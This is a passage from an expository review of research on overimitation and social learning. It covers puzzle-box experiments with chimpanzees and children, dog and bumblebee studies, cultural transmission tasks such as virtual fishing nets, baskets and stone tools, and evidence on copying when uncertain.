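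But the answer is only partial, because opening the door was useful, and the chimpanzees could have copied the door's movement without copying the demonstrator's hand. The evidence from the useless part of the demonstration, moving the bolt, is weaker. The demonstrator moved the bolt in one of two ways, but most chimpanzees found that they could slip the rod through a gap behind it and never needed to move it. Only five removed the bolt, and they did not consistently use the method they had seen.

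Tennie and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with several puzzle boxes that each had two solutions. Two-year-old children copied actions, goals and results on their first attempt. The apes showed some copying, but only when the researchers averaged across attempts. This supports the view that apes copy less readily than children, though it does not settle what the Ngamba chimpanzees were doing.

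The distinction matters less for whether a learner keeps a puzzling step than for what the learner could pass on. A chimpanzee that has learned "poke here, then there" has kept a useless step, even if it worked out the poking movement itself. Learning a series of places would be enough to pass on a procedure made of familiar actions, but not one that depends on an unfamiliar movement, such as tying a knot.

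### The children

Horner and Whiten gave the same task to 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland, with a sticker as the reward. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, and were eager to show how well they could do it. So in the main experiment, the experimenter told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left the room while a hidden camera recorded them.

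The children copied the useless steps anyway, and seeing inside the box made no significant difference. They also nearly always moved the bolt and the door as they had seen. Children of this age can usually tell which physical changes to a device matter, so Horner and Whiten doubt that the children lacked the knowledge to recognize the useless steps. They think it more likely that the children attended to the demonstrator's actions and assumed they were deliberate.

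Copying the top steps wasted only a little time, and by the keep-or-drop rule, such a quick step can be worth keeping even if it probably does nothing. But a child who went straight to the front and failed could go back and try the top. If the top steps take ten seconds and each attempt at the front takes another ten, trying the front first is quicker on average unless the top steps are more likely than not to matter. So if the children only wanted the sticker quickly, they must have thought it quite likely that the top steps did something. They may not have been in a hurry, though, since nobody had asked them to work quickly.

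The comparison between species also has a weakness, because the demonstrator was human and so only the children watched a member of their own species. Chimpanzees might treat puzzling steps differently if their mother or an experienced member of their group demonstrated them.

The steps performed on the top of the box were useless in both versions, so the experiment can show the disadvantages of copying but not its benefits. The chimpanzees that copied these steps on the opaque box chose reasonably given the information they had, but they gained nothing by it.

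In *Imitation of causally opaque versus causally transparent tool use*, McGuigan, Whiten and colleagues (2007) repeated the comparison with three- and five-year-olds and added a video demonstration. After a live demonstration, both age groups copied the useless steps whether the box was clear or opaque. After a video, only the five-year-olds still did.

The three-year-olds copied less from the video, which McGuigan and colleagues describe as giving the children less information. If children copy because they don't know how the box works, we might expect less information to make them copy more. The three-year-olds may have had trouble following the details on a screen, or felt less inclined to copy somebody who was not in the room. Either way, three-year-olds do not copy every deliberate action they see.

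Ignorance also does not easily explain the effect of age. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025), children start copying useless steps between 18 months and three years of age, and such copying becomes more common through childhood and into adulthood. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, note that adults have copied such steps more faithfully than preschoolers. Adults know far more than three-year-olds about rods and barriers, so if people copied these steps only because they misunderstood the box, adults should copy them less.

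### Whether children believe the useless steps work

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children really do misunderstand the box, because watching the adult misleads them. Under their explanation, which they call automatic causal encoding, a child who sees an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object automatically treats each action as part of how the object works, even when the child can see that it isn't. This would help children learn quickly about devices with hidden workings, but it would mislead them whenever an adult did something pointless on purpose.

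If the process is automatic, children should find it hard to stop. Lyons and colleagues first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot unnecessary actions. For instance, the experimenter would tap a plastic jar with a feather, then unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur. He asked the children which actions he had to do and which were silly, and praised them for correct answers. Then he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, using both necessary and unnecessary actions. He told the child to get it out however they wanted, and left.

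In the study by Lyons and colleagues, the children copied the useless actions on all three objects. Their odds of performing the useless action were 147 times as high as those of a group who had seen no demonstration for one object, and about 22 and 5 times as high for the other two. The children who had been best at spotting silly actions copied as often as the rest.

The experimenter then told the children that the study was over and gave them a prize. Pretending to be in a hurry, he asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. This gave the child a practical reason to open the objects quickly, but copying did not fall significantly for two of the objects. It fell for the third, but the children still performed the useless action about four times as often as those who had seen no demonstration.

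In another experiment, the experimenter warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what was necessary. They copied the unnecessary actions about as often as children who had received no warning. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate reduction, but a clear instruction evidently did not stop the copying.

The children did not copy everything. With one object, the adult used an awkward handle to turn a basket, which was a useless step. Of the children who saw him use that handle and copied the step, 78% found an easier way to turn the basket. They made the same change to the object as the adult but improved on his method. This weakens the strictest version of automatic encoding, as Lyons and colleagues acknowledge. Tennie and colleagues suspected something similar of the chimpanzees, which may have acted in the same place as the demonstrator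 but used their own movements.

The best evidence that beliefs about causes influence copying comes from a further test by Lyons and colleagues, which Hoehl and colleagues describe. Five-year-olds watched an adult perform the useless action on a second container. The children copied the action when a bridge joined this container to the one with the reward, but when a gap separated the two, they performed it no more often than children who had not seen it. If the children had wanted only to please the adult, the gap should have made no difference.

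Other results are harder to reconcile with an automatic process. Hoehl and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which children of similar ages stopped copying useless steps once the experimenter declared the experiment over. In their own experiment, one adult showed children a long way to get a reward, and a second adult showed them a short way. The children switched to the short way if the second adult had been communicative. Otherwise they kept using the useless steps, even though they had just seen someone get the reward without them. The second adult's demonstration provided the same evidence about the mechanism in both cases, so the difference must have come from how the children regarded the person demonstrating it.

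Many researchers think children copy useless steps mainly for social reasons, either to build a relationship with the demonstrator or because they take the demonstration to show how people are supposed to do the task. On the second view, as Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain, a child assumes that everybody ought to perform the step and that leaving it out is a mistake. If children copy because they are unsure about causes, they should stop once they are confident that a step does nothing, whoever is watching. If they copy for social reasons, it should matter who is present, and they should object when others omit the step even if the reward comes out. There is evidence for both explanations. The gap between the containers reduced copying, as expected if children are thinking about causes. But preschoolers have also protested when a puppet left out useless steps and still got the reward.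 In another study, children who had seen one adult use the long method and another use the short one used the method of whichever adult stayed in the room. In the study by Marsh and colleagues, where 62% of children copied at least one pointless gesture, the copiers rated it as less sensible than non-copiers did. Social motives and uncertainty about causes probably both play a part, in proportions that depend on the task.

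### Other apes and dogs

When an ape can't see how a box works, copying can be useful, but the ape may not be able to do it. Horner and Whiten discuss an earlier experiment in which orangutans watched a human and another orangutan work a lever on an opaque box. The orangutans could not see what the lever did, so copying its movements was the only practical way to get the food, but they failed to copy them. Horner and Whiten suspect that the movements were too small or too similar for the orangutans to tell apart, though they cannot rule out a difference between species.

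Hoehl and colleagues cite later studies of orangutans and bonobos as consistent with the results from Ngamba. Huber and colleagues summarise the bonobo study, in which most of the children copied useless actions but no bonobo did. The actions had no physical connection to the reward, so this result resembles the chimpanzees' behaviour with the clear box and is weak evidence of what bonobos would do with an opaque one. Huber and colleagues also say that no great ape tested in this way has copied a useless action, but they overlook the six chimpanzees who began with the opaque box.

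Dogs seem to fall somewhere between apes and children. Huber and colleagues asked owners to touch two coloured dots on a wall with their noses, then nose open a sliding door with food behind it. The dots were 1.3 metres from the door and had no effect on it. Of 45 dogs who saw their owner touch the dots, 22 touched at least one, compared with 2 of 15 who saw only the door. Only two dogs copied the full sequence, touching the dots in the right order and pushing the door in the right direction. Most of the others may simply have become interested in the dots because their owners had been there.

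Huber and colleagues suggest that the dogs treated the exercise as a social game, like fetch. They doubt that the dogs thought the dots opened the door, and the study doesn't show that they did. Dogs with special training were more likely to copy, which fits this idea but could also mean that they were better at learning from people. In the earlier study with a useless lever, 54% of dingoes also copied both actions on their first trial, a smaller share than among the dogs. So living with people may encourage this sort of copying, but animals that aren't pets can do it too.

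### Visitors who did not know they were in an experiment

People in a laboratory may copy because they think the experimenter expects it. To avoid this, the experiment in *Social Learning in the Real-World* used a transparent version of the puzzle box, placed among the games in a science area at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a woman posing as another visitor used the rod on the top of the box, then got a note out through the front. She laughed at the note, put everything back and moved on to another exhibit. She gave no instructions and performed the sequence only once.

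Of 100 people who saw the demonstration, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 who tried the box without one. Adults copied as much as children. Of the 84 who moved the bolt, 78 used the method they had seen. All participants said afterwards that they had not realised they were in an experiment.

The researchers conclude that the visitors probably copied because they thought the steps contained useful information. The visitors had no reason to please a stranger who had left, and one person using a box once is not much evidence of a custom. This is a good argument against direct social pressure as the explanation. But visitors to a games area might reasonably assume that the top of the box is part of the game, and be in no hurry to get the note out. They could then copy the steps without any mistaken belief about the mechanism.

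Three problems make the exact size of the effect uncertain, though they seem unlikely to account for a difference as large as 84% against 15%. The researchers recorded only people who succeeded in getting the note, so the results leave out anyone who gave up. Some visitors intended for the demonstration group started on the box too early and went into the comparison group instead, which may have given that group more people who like to work things out alone. And the two people who recorded the visitors' actions knew who had seen the demonstration, because one had performed it and the other had watched it.

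### Different cultures and different tasks

Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, estimate that about 60% of overimitation studies up to that time had used Horner and Whiten's puzzle-box design. The demonstrator in this design uses the same rod for the useful and useless steps, which may make the useless ones look more relevant.

Frick and colleagues gave a different task to 208 children aged 5 to 12 in France and rural Serbia. The children were given a pipe cleaner and a piece of string and had to lift a small bucket out of a jar. About a third worked out how to bend the pipe cleaner into a hook. Some of those who failed then watched an adult circle the jar with the string, which did nothing, before making a hook. A third of these children copied the circling. This rate was much lower than in most puzzle-box studies, perhaps because the string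 and the hook were separate tools. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* later tested this possibility, along with the effect of earlier failure.

There was no clear difference in copying between France and Serbia, although boys copied more than girls in both. But children in both countries go to school, and Frick and colleagues cite another study in which children without formal schooling copied useless steps only from the age of seven. If that finding holds up, school may partly explain why children in other studies started earlier, because adults at school often ask children to follow a procedure before they understand its purpose.

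Researchers also differ in what they count as copying. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, point out that a child who taps a box once usually gets the same score as one who taps it five times, even if the demonstrator tapped three times. Many studies also ignore the order of the steps. This scoring is enough to tell whether a child keeps a step at all, but a procedure that depends on the right number of taps in the right order could fail even when the copy was scored as perfect.

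Marin and colleagues present no new data, but they identify a gap in the research on opaque procedures. Few studies, if any, use a sequence with no tangible product or reward, such as a religious ritual, where leaving out a step would usually have no visible effect.

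## Experiments in which the puzzling step matters

The puzzle-box experiments could measure only what learners waste by copying. Researchers need a different task to measure what learners lose by leaving a step out, one in which the step affects the result but can't be seen in the finished product. Derex, Godelle and Raymond (2012) built such a task on a computer for *Social learners require process information to outperform individual learners*.

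### The fishing net

Players designed virtual fishing nets. They chose a square grid of 9 to 49 attaching points, set its spacing, laid ropes of three thicknesses between the points and tied knots where they liked. The program sent 500 fish at the net and scored it by the number and size of the fish caught. Small fish slipped through wide meshes, large ones could break the net and end the fishing, and thick ropes made the net easier for fish to see.

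Two rules concerned the order of building. Where two ropes crossed at an attaching point, the player had to knot them together before laying another rope, and ropes had to be laid from thickest to thinnest. Breaking either rule lowered the expected score but did not change how the net looked. A player can lay six ropes, two of each thickness, in 720 orders, only eight of which run from thickest to thinnest. A picture of the finished net doesn't show which order its maker used.

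The 120 adults played in groups of five, with 15 trials each and three minutes to build each net. After every trial, all players saw the scores of the others in their group. Eight groups saw nothing more and had to learn individually. Another eight could click on a score to see a picture of the net (product information). The last eight could replay the net's construction step by step (process information). Players won money according to their rank within the group.

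On the first trial, 87% of players failed to build a working net. Over all 15 trials, players with process information scored higher than players with product information (P = 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur only 3% of the time if the two kinds of information were equally useful) and higher than individual learners (P < 0.001). Players with product information, who saw pictures of the nets, did not score significantly higher than individual learners (P = 0.16). With only eight groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the pictures.

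The advantage of process over product information is less certain when measured by each player's best single net instead of the total (P = 0.09). The best player in each group did about equally well in all three conditions, so process information seems mainly to have helped the other players catch up. Consistent with this, Derex and colleagues also found that lower-ranked players looked at more of other people's nets.

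Copying also led players to settle on a net shape that was not the best available. Players who could see other people's work came to build similar nets, even in groups with no contact with one another. The game rewarded the total over all trials, so a player with a decent net took a risk by trying something new.

It is also unclear how much the players with process information were copying. They might have reproduced a successful sequence without understanding it, or watched several sequences and worked out that knots must come before the next rope. The program gave them a hint by reminding them that the process mattered each time a net broke or they ignored the knotting rule. Players within these groups built their nets in similar sequences, which suggests copying. But the sequences were also more alike across separate groups than in the other conditions, which would be expected if many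 players had discovered the same rules. The experiment therefore shows that seeing the process helps, but not whether a learner should copy it or infer the reasons behind it.

Players also learned their scores within minutes. If the scores had arrived weeks later, players who saw only pictures would have had little chance of discovering the rules by trial and error, but players who saw the process would have found it harder to tell whose process to copy.

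### When the finished object is enough

Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution*, found no advantage in learning how an object was made over seeing only the finished object. They divided 700 people into 70 small groups that made paper planes, with new members gradually replacing earlier ones, as generations do in a society. Some groups could watch others fold, some could see only finished planes and some received teaching. The planes improved under each of these conditions.

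A finished paper plane reveals most of what its maker did. Derex and colleagues point out that the creases show the position, angle and sequence of the folds. Most people also made paper planes as children, so they already know roughly how to fold one.

In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) gave 190 people a less familiar task. Each had five minutes to build a basket that would carry as much dry rice as possible for five metres, using 13 materials that included string, bubble wrap, drinking straws and drawing pins. Ten people worked alone and made six baskets each. The rest formed chains of six, in which each person made one basket after seeing earlier members' baskets, watching them build or talking to them.

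The baskets improved by similar amounts in all four conditions. The last basket carried more than the first for all ten people who worked alone, in eight of the ten chains whose members saw only finished baskets, eight of the ten whose members watched the building, and seven of the ten whose members received teaching. People who saw only finished baskets copied the materials less faithfully from one basket to the next, but their baskets still improved. People who knew how well the previous basket had done tended to change more when it had done badly, so some of the less faithful copying was sensible.

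Teaching did reduce breakage, which the weight of rice did not capture. Excluding the first basket in each series, 1 of 50 baskets broke in the teaching chains, compared with 14 of 50 where people saw finished baskets, 10 of 50 where they watched the building and 15 of 50 where they worked alone. Zwirner and Thornton suggest that teachers could pass on what they had learned from using their baskets, such as weak points that a newcomer would not notice by looking.

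The comparison between product and process information is confounded, however, because only the people who inspected finished baskets learned how much rice each had carried. Those who watched baskets being built may have gained something from seeing the process but lost about as much by not knowing which baskets were worth copying.

In an earlier study, groups built weight-bearing devices from reeds and clay. Groups that watched others build improved over time, and groups that saw only completed devices did not. Zwirner and Thornton point out that the people who saw only completed devices did not know which ones held the most weight, and might have done better if they had. The fishing-net study avoids this problem because every player saw the scores.

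### Tasks that are hard to copy even after watching

Watching how something is done is not always enough to learn it. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) studied how 184 adults passed on the skill of making Oldowan stone tools, which first appear about 2.5 million years ago and are made by striking sharp flakes from one stone with another. Teaching improved transmission of the skill on six measures, and improved it more when the teacher could use language. Transmission did not improve when learners only watched or saw the results.

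The chains began with an expert, and later members did not improve on the expert's skill. Teaching slowed the loss of skill along the chain. The study therefore measured how well a skill is preserved, while the plane and basket studies measured how much a design improves. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* also counts only six to eight trials between tutor and apprentice in each condition, so a modest benefit from watching could have gone unnoticed.

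A beginner watching a stoneworker sees every blow but may not know what the expert looked for on the stone before choosing where to strike. The process can be as opaque as the product if the important part is a judgement. A teacher can point out the right edge or explain why a blow failed.

Morgan and colleagues take their results to support the view that stone toolmaking favoured the evolution of teaching and language. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* disputes the evidence for early cultural transmission and argues that early humans could have worked out the basic techniques through their own reasoning and coordination. If so, teaching can improve the transmission of a skill that individuals can also discover alone.

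Zwirner and Thornton's basket study left open whether a more opaque object would have given a different result. *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution* (Lucas, Kings and colleagues, 2020), which Thornton co-wrote, later compared two tasks under the same procedure. The 624 participants made containers for marbles, either folding a floating one from a sheet of waterproof paper or making a carrying one from 30 pipe cleaners. In pilot tests, beginners could reproduce the paper containers by inspecting them, but needed the maker's help to reproduce the pipe-cleaner ones accurately because the fuzzy wires hid how the pieces joined.

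As in the basket study, chains of people learned from finished containers, by watching or by being taught, while others worked alone and made ten containers each. This time, learners in all three kinds of chain had access to social information for seven minutes and knew how well earlier containers had performed. Paper containers improved at a similar rate in every condition. With pipe cleaners, taught chains improved faster than chains that watched (P = 0.025), but not significantly faster than chains that saw only finished containers (P = 0.21).

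The watchers did no better than the people who saw only finished containers, although they should have if watching is the remedy for an opaque product. Lucas and colleagues note one possible reason. To keep the time equal, they did not let the watchers see the whole construction of one of the two containers they could learn from, so a watcher might have missed the join that mattered.

With pipe cleaners, people working alone improved as fast as the taught chains and faster than the other chains. Teaching still helped, because the last person in a taught chain, who had never made a container before, did about as well as a solo builder who was on a tenth attempt and could remember the previous nine. Teaching also helped to preserve good designs. A container that followed a very successful one usually held fewer marbles, but the drop was smaller in the taught chains.

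### Whether opacity explains the different results

The table sets out what the finished object hid in each task and which learners did best.

| Task | What the finished object hides | Who did best |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual fishing net (Derex and colleagues) | The order of ropes and knots | People who saw the process |
| Paper planes (Caldwell and Millen) | Very little | No condition was necessary for improvement |
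| Baskets (Zwirner and Thornton) | Some joins and weak points | No clear winner by weight, but taught builders had fewer breakages |
| Reed-and-clay devices | The building steps | People who watched the building |
| Stone tools (Morgan and colleagues) | Where and how the maker struck | Taught learners, especially with language |
| Paper containers (Lucas and colleagues) | Very little | No clear winner |
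| Pipe-cleaner containers (Lucas and colleagues) | How the wires join | Taught learners did better than watchers, but not clearly better than people who saw the product |

Opacity explains part of this pattern. When people could tell from the finished object how to make it, they gained little from also watching someone make it. The fishing-net and reed-and-clay studies fit the idea that watching helps when the finished object doesn't show how it was made. The studies of stone tools and pipe-cleaner containers fit less well, because both objects were opaque and watching alone brought no clear benefit.

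Familiarity, rather than opacity, might explain some of the results. People knew about paper planes before the experiment, but probably few had built anything like the virtual nets. The two explanations are hard to separate, because someone who has folded many planes can learn more from a plane's creases. But familiarity alone does not explain why the baskets, which were new to most participants, still improved when people saw only the finished product.

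Difficulty is a more serious alternative, because a learner can understand every step of juggling and still drop the balls. In Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017), *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, help from an experienced partner made the most complex knots, but not simpler ones, easier to learn than seeing the finished knots did. It also worked better than step-by-step pictures of the process. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* reaches a similar result by simulation. Groups did better by spending more time on teaching, even at the expense of innovation, when individuals could not master a task alone in the time available, and by spending more time on innovation when the task was easier.

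Difficulty can therefore explain why teaching helps with stone tools and complex knots, whether or not the finished product shows how it was made. It explains the fishing-net result less well, because laying virtual ropes takes no manual skill and players in all three conditions faced the same problem. The most direct test would be to run the game with and without the ordering rules. Without them, a picture of the net would show everything that affected the score, so if opacity was the reason process information helped, most of its advantage should disappear. Derex and colleagues ran only the version with the rules.

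The fishing-net study is nonetheless the best evidence here that learners lose something when they cannot see a necessary step. It does not show how often learners should expect such steps. The experimenters chose the value of p, the chance in the keep-or-drop rule that a step matters. It was zero for the useless steps in the box experiments and one for the ordering rules in Derex and colleagues' study. A learner facing an unfamiliar procedure outside the laboratory has to estimate p from something else.

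### Chimpanzees and a box they could not open alone

The people who learned alone in these experiments could all improve with practice. Social learning would matter more if it gave learners a skill they could not discover alone, and two studies published in 2024 tested whether it can do so in animals.

Some researchers think that apes learn from one another only where or on what to act, and reinvent the technique themselves. Tennie and colleagues suspected this of the Ngamba chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) looked for a skill too hard for chimpanzees to reinvent.

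The experiment involved 66 chimpanzees living in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. Each group had a box that dispensed peanuts, with about 75 wooden balls lying around it. To get a few peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in a hole, and let the drawer go back.

In three months, no chimpanzee opened the box as intended. The chimpanzees were interested in it, and in the first week both groups broke off the lid and ate the peanuts inside. The boxes stayed in the enclosures for another eight months, and the keepers never found a ball inside, although nobody monitored the boxes as closely during this period.

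The researchers then trained one adult female from each group, out of sight of the others. Even with help, the training took eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, each group had 39 two-hour sessions in which the trained female could use the box. Fourteen other chimpanzees learned to work it, and all had been nearby for at least nine successful demonstrations. Many others watched but never learned, including Renate, who was nearby for 406 successful demonstrations.

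Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested whether watching had helped by comparing the order in which the chimpanzees learned with the record of who had watched whom. Chimpanzees who had seen more successes learned sooner. The analysis estimated that a chimpanzee who had seen ten successes would solve the task at least 5.6 times as fast as a similar one who had seen none. Its estimate of how much of the learning was social was much less precise, with a plausible range of 18.5% to 100% of cases.

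The two periods differed in other ways besides the presence of the trained female. In the second, the box was attached to the mesh of the indoor quarters, and an experimenter supplied the peanuts and threw balls into the enclosure. These changes may have made the box easier or more attractive to use. They do not readily explain why the chimpanzees who had watched more learned sooner, unless those who spent more time near the box also had more practice.

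The first three months also can't show that the skill was impossible to discover alone. If each chimpanzee had a 4% chance of solving the box in that time, there would still be about a 7% chance that all 66 would fail, assuming they worked independently. The safer conclusion is that chimpanzees rarely solve this task without help.

The results also do not establish that the chimpanzees copied actions. Chimpanzees can already pick up a ball, pull a drawer and put one object into another, so one might have learned from the trained female that the ball goes in the drawer, then worked out how to get it there by itself. That would be goal emulation, perhaps helped by seeing where she stood and what she touched. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think their results suggest that chimpanzees can copy know-how, but leave it to later studies to separate this from simpler kinds of learning.

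Van Leeuwen and colleagues taught only one method. Showing each group a different but equally effective method, as Horner and Whiten did with the door of their box, would help to distinguish between the possible explanations.

### Bumblebees and a step without a reward

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, used a task in which the first step gave no reward. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab, which turned a clear lid and uncovered sugar solution. The bee could see the sugar from the start, but had to turn away from it to reach the blue tab.

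Two colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third for 24 days. No bee opened one, though one bee pushed a blue tab fully aside. Bees do explore such devices. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) reports that, without any demonstration, some bees opened a simpler box in which one push led directly to the sugar.

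The researchers had difficulty training demonstrators. The bees would not push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it, which they later gradually removed. Trained bees still often tried the red tab first. A bee that kept only the actions that directly brought a reward would have stopped pushing the blue tab and gotten no food, which is a clear case of wrongful omission.

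The researchers then let 15 untrained bees, the observers, forage alongside a demonstrator. After 30 to 40 sessions together, five observers could open the box alone, although they had never received a reward for the first step. Two of the five opened ten or more boxes in later solo sessions. The observers had no more than about 13 hours with the boxes, compared with 36 or 72 hours for the colonies without a demonstrator. But the researchers had picked the most motivated foragers as observers, which would have given that group some advantage.

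The demonstrators turned out to use two techniques. Some pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red one. Others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. Five of the ten bees paired with squeezers learned the task, but none of the five paired with the other demonstrators did. With so few bees, this could be luck. If technique made no difference, all five learners would still have been paired with squeezers about 8% of the time.

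If the difference is real, it suggests how the bees learned. Squeezing brings the blue tab closer in time and space to the sugar, so a bee could more easily associate the two. Observers also often walked just behind the demonstrator, close enough to touch it with their antennae. A bee that followed a squeezer round the red tab would make much the same movement and arrive at the sugar. Bridges and colleagues propose that this let the observers reproduce the technique without imitating it. The learners spent more time following than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.06).

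On this explanation, the demonstrator led the observer through the necessary step, and the observer learned the task through ordinary learning from rewards. It need not have understood why the blue tab mattered or copied a movement it had seen. The learners later squeezed too, but this does not settle whether they copied the movement, because no bee learned from a demonstrator that used the other technique. Letting bees watch through a clear partition, where they could see the demonstrator but not follow it, would help show whether seeing the movements is enough.

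## Do learners copy more when they are unsure?

The chimpanzees and bumblebees in these experiments had no working method of their own, so they had little to lose by copying. A learner who already has an idea of what to do must decide how much to trust it. The models described earlier, including the Bayesian one, favour copying more when the learner's own evidence is poor, a strategy biologists call "copy when uncertain". The strategy would work well for opaque procedures if learners who don't know what a step does also felt unsure about it.

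Experimenters can't observe uncertainty directly, so they can make a task harder, let the learner succeed or fail at it before the demonstration, or ask how confident the learner is. Difficulty, earlier failure and low confidence usually go together, but a learner can be sure of a wrong answer on a hard task, and a child who has just opened a drawer may not know why it opened.

### Confidence and difficulty

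Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) asked for confidence ratings in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, which reports four computer experiments with 255 adults, almost all students, who earned more for correct answers. In the first experiment, 99 participants watched apples flash up at two virtual feeding sites and had to pick the richer one. The number of apples varied from flash to flash, and one flash in ten at each site was misleading. About half of the participants then chose a site, rated their confidence from one to seven, saw what 4 to 12 other people had chosen, and chose again. The rest saw the other people's choices first.

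Less confident participants were more likely to switch answers when most of the others disagreed with them. The same happened in a second experiment, where 57 people had four seconds to judge whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles. In both experiments, less confident participants were also more likely to be wrong, so they had more reason to switch.

Nobody assigned participants to feel confident or unsure, so personality differences could explain part of this result. Modest people might both give low ratings and defer to others. The third experiment helps because it varied the difficulty of the task instead. Its 38 participants could either study a problem themselves, paying for the time they took, or see the answers of one, three or five other people for free. They learned beforehand how hard each problem was, and they chose other people's answers more often when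 it was hard.

Turning to other people on hard problems made more sense for some tasks than for others. When participants compared the lengths of two lines on their own, they earned less on the harder problems. Earnings from working alone showed no clear drop with the rotated shapes, but participants still turned to other people when the program labeled a problem hard. They may have been responding partly to the label. The participants who worked alone on the hardest shapes may also have been the ones who were good at them, which would hide a real drop.

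Morgan and colleagues modelled the apple task on animal foraging experiments, and they cite studies in which rats and nine-spined sticklebacks, a small fish, also copied when uncertain. Because animals can't rate their confidence, "uncertain" in these studies means that the animal had poor information, which researchers can control.

Copying because a task is hard can also lead to worse results. According to *Increased initial task difficulty drives social foragers to develop sub-optimal conformity*, animals that foraged together and faced a harder task at the start came to behave alike, although a mix of behaviours would have served them better.

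Children seem to take some years to learn when to copy. In *The Development of Adaptive Conformity in Young Children* (2014), Morgan, Laland and Harris asked children to make judgements about numbers and let them see what other people had decided. Older children used these decisions to improve their own answers, but younger ones did not. The children were also poor at using the difficulty of the task to decide when to copy. Younger children responded only to unanimous majorities, while older children were sensitive even to small majorities. So if a single person leaves out a step, a younger child might disregard everyone who performs it.

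*The ontogeny of selective social learning* reports that young children do respond to uncertainty, switching between following the majority and following whoever gets the best results depending on how uncertain the task is. The two findings are compatible, because a child might use uncertainty to decide whom to copy but not whether to copy.

### What the learner has already tried

Williamson, Meltzoff and Markman (2008), in *Prior Experiences and Perceived Efficacy Influence 3-Year-Olds’ Imitation*, gave 24 three-year-olds an easy or a difficult first attempt at a task. In one version, the child opened the first of three drawers to get a toy. For half the children, putty in the back of the drawer made it stick. An adult then pressed a button on the front of the second drawer and opened it smoothly. The button did nothing. The child then had a turn with the third drawer, which always opened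 easily. In the other version, the children drove toy cars along a track, and for half of the children a hidden fishing reel held back the first car.

After a difficult first attempt, children copied the adult's method on 54% of trials, compared with 17% after an easy one. Children in the easy group used the adult's method no more often than they had before seeing it. Each group had only 12 children, with two trials each, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the researchers assigned the children to groups at random and showed everyone the same demonstration.

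A stuck drawer shakes a child's confidence, but it is also evidence about the mechanism. Suppose a child thinks there is a 10% chance that the drawers have a catch that the button releases. Drawers with a catch stick 90% of the time when somebody just pulls them, and drawers without one stick 10% of the time. If the first drawer sticks, the chance of a catch rises to 50%, and if it opens easily, the chance falls to about 1%. A child who reasoned like this would have a good reason to copy more after a struggle, although in this case the drawer stuck because of putty, not a catch.

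In *Own and others' prior experiences influence children's imitation of causal acts*, Williamson and Meltzoff found that children also copied more after watching someone else struggle. These children were even more likely to copy than those who had tried the task themselves. This suggests that they had learned something about the task and were not simply frustrated by their own failure.

Even after difficulty, children copy selectively. In a second experiment by Williamson and colleagues, 36 children began with a container that was hard to open. They copied the adult's extra action on 54% of trials when the adult then opened the next container, but on only 17% or 13% (in two versions of the experiment) when the adult failed to open it.

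The third experiment tested whether children remember a step they don't need yet. Another 36 children began with a container that opened easily. Some then saw the adult perform the extra action and open the second container. The experimenter secretly locked the third container, and unlocked it only if the child performed the extra action. On 88% of trials, the children first tried their own method. When it failed, many remembered what the adult had done. Children who had seen the adult succeed performed the extra action on 83% of trials, compared with 50% when the adult had failed and 8% when there was no demonstration.

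These children remembered the extra step and could put it back without another demonstration. The conditions were unusually favourable, because they had to remember only one action for a short time and could tell at once from the locked drawer that something was missing.

*Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) examined how earlier failure affects copying in older children. 131 French and German nine- and ten-year-olds had one minute to hook a bucket out of a bottle, a task from earlier work by Frick and colleagues. About 69% succeeded. All the children then watched a video of an adult performing a useless action and bending a pipe cleaner into a hook, and tried again. In the statistical model, the estimated chance of copying the useless action was 73% for children who had failed the first time and 51% for those who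 had succeeded.

The researchers did not decide who would fail, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as skill or willingness to follow adults. The groups also differed in what they could learn from the video. Children who had already made a hook could see that the useless action was the only new part and ignore it, while the others had to work out which of two new actions mattered.

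The study randomly assigned children to see one tool or two. The modeled chance of copying was 74% when the adult made a useless loop in the pipe cleaner that became the hook, and 50% when the adult instead circled the bottle with a piece of string. This fits the suggestion that a shared tool makes useless steps look more relevant. But a loop at the end of a hook could also look like a handle, unlike string around a bottle, so the two useless actions may not have seemed equally pointless.

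The same paper describes an experiment by Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2013) in which children who had already solved a task on their own copied fewer useless steps than children who had not. If copying were as automatic as Lyons and colleagues propose, a child's own experience should not make this much difference. A child who has opened a box without the extra step has good evidence that the step isn't needed to open it.

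### Adults who give others too little weight

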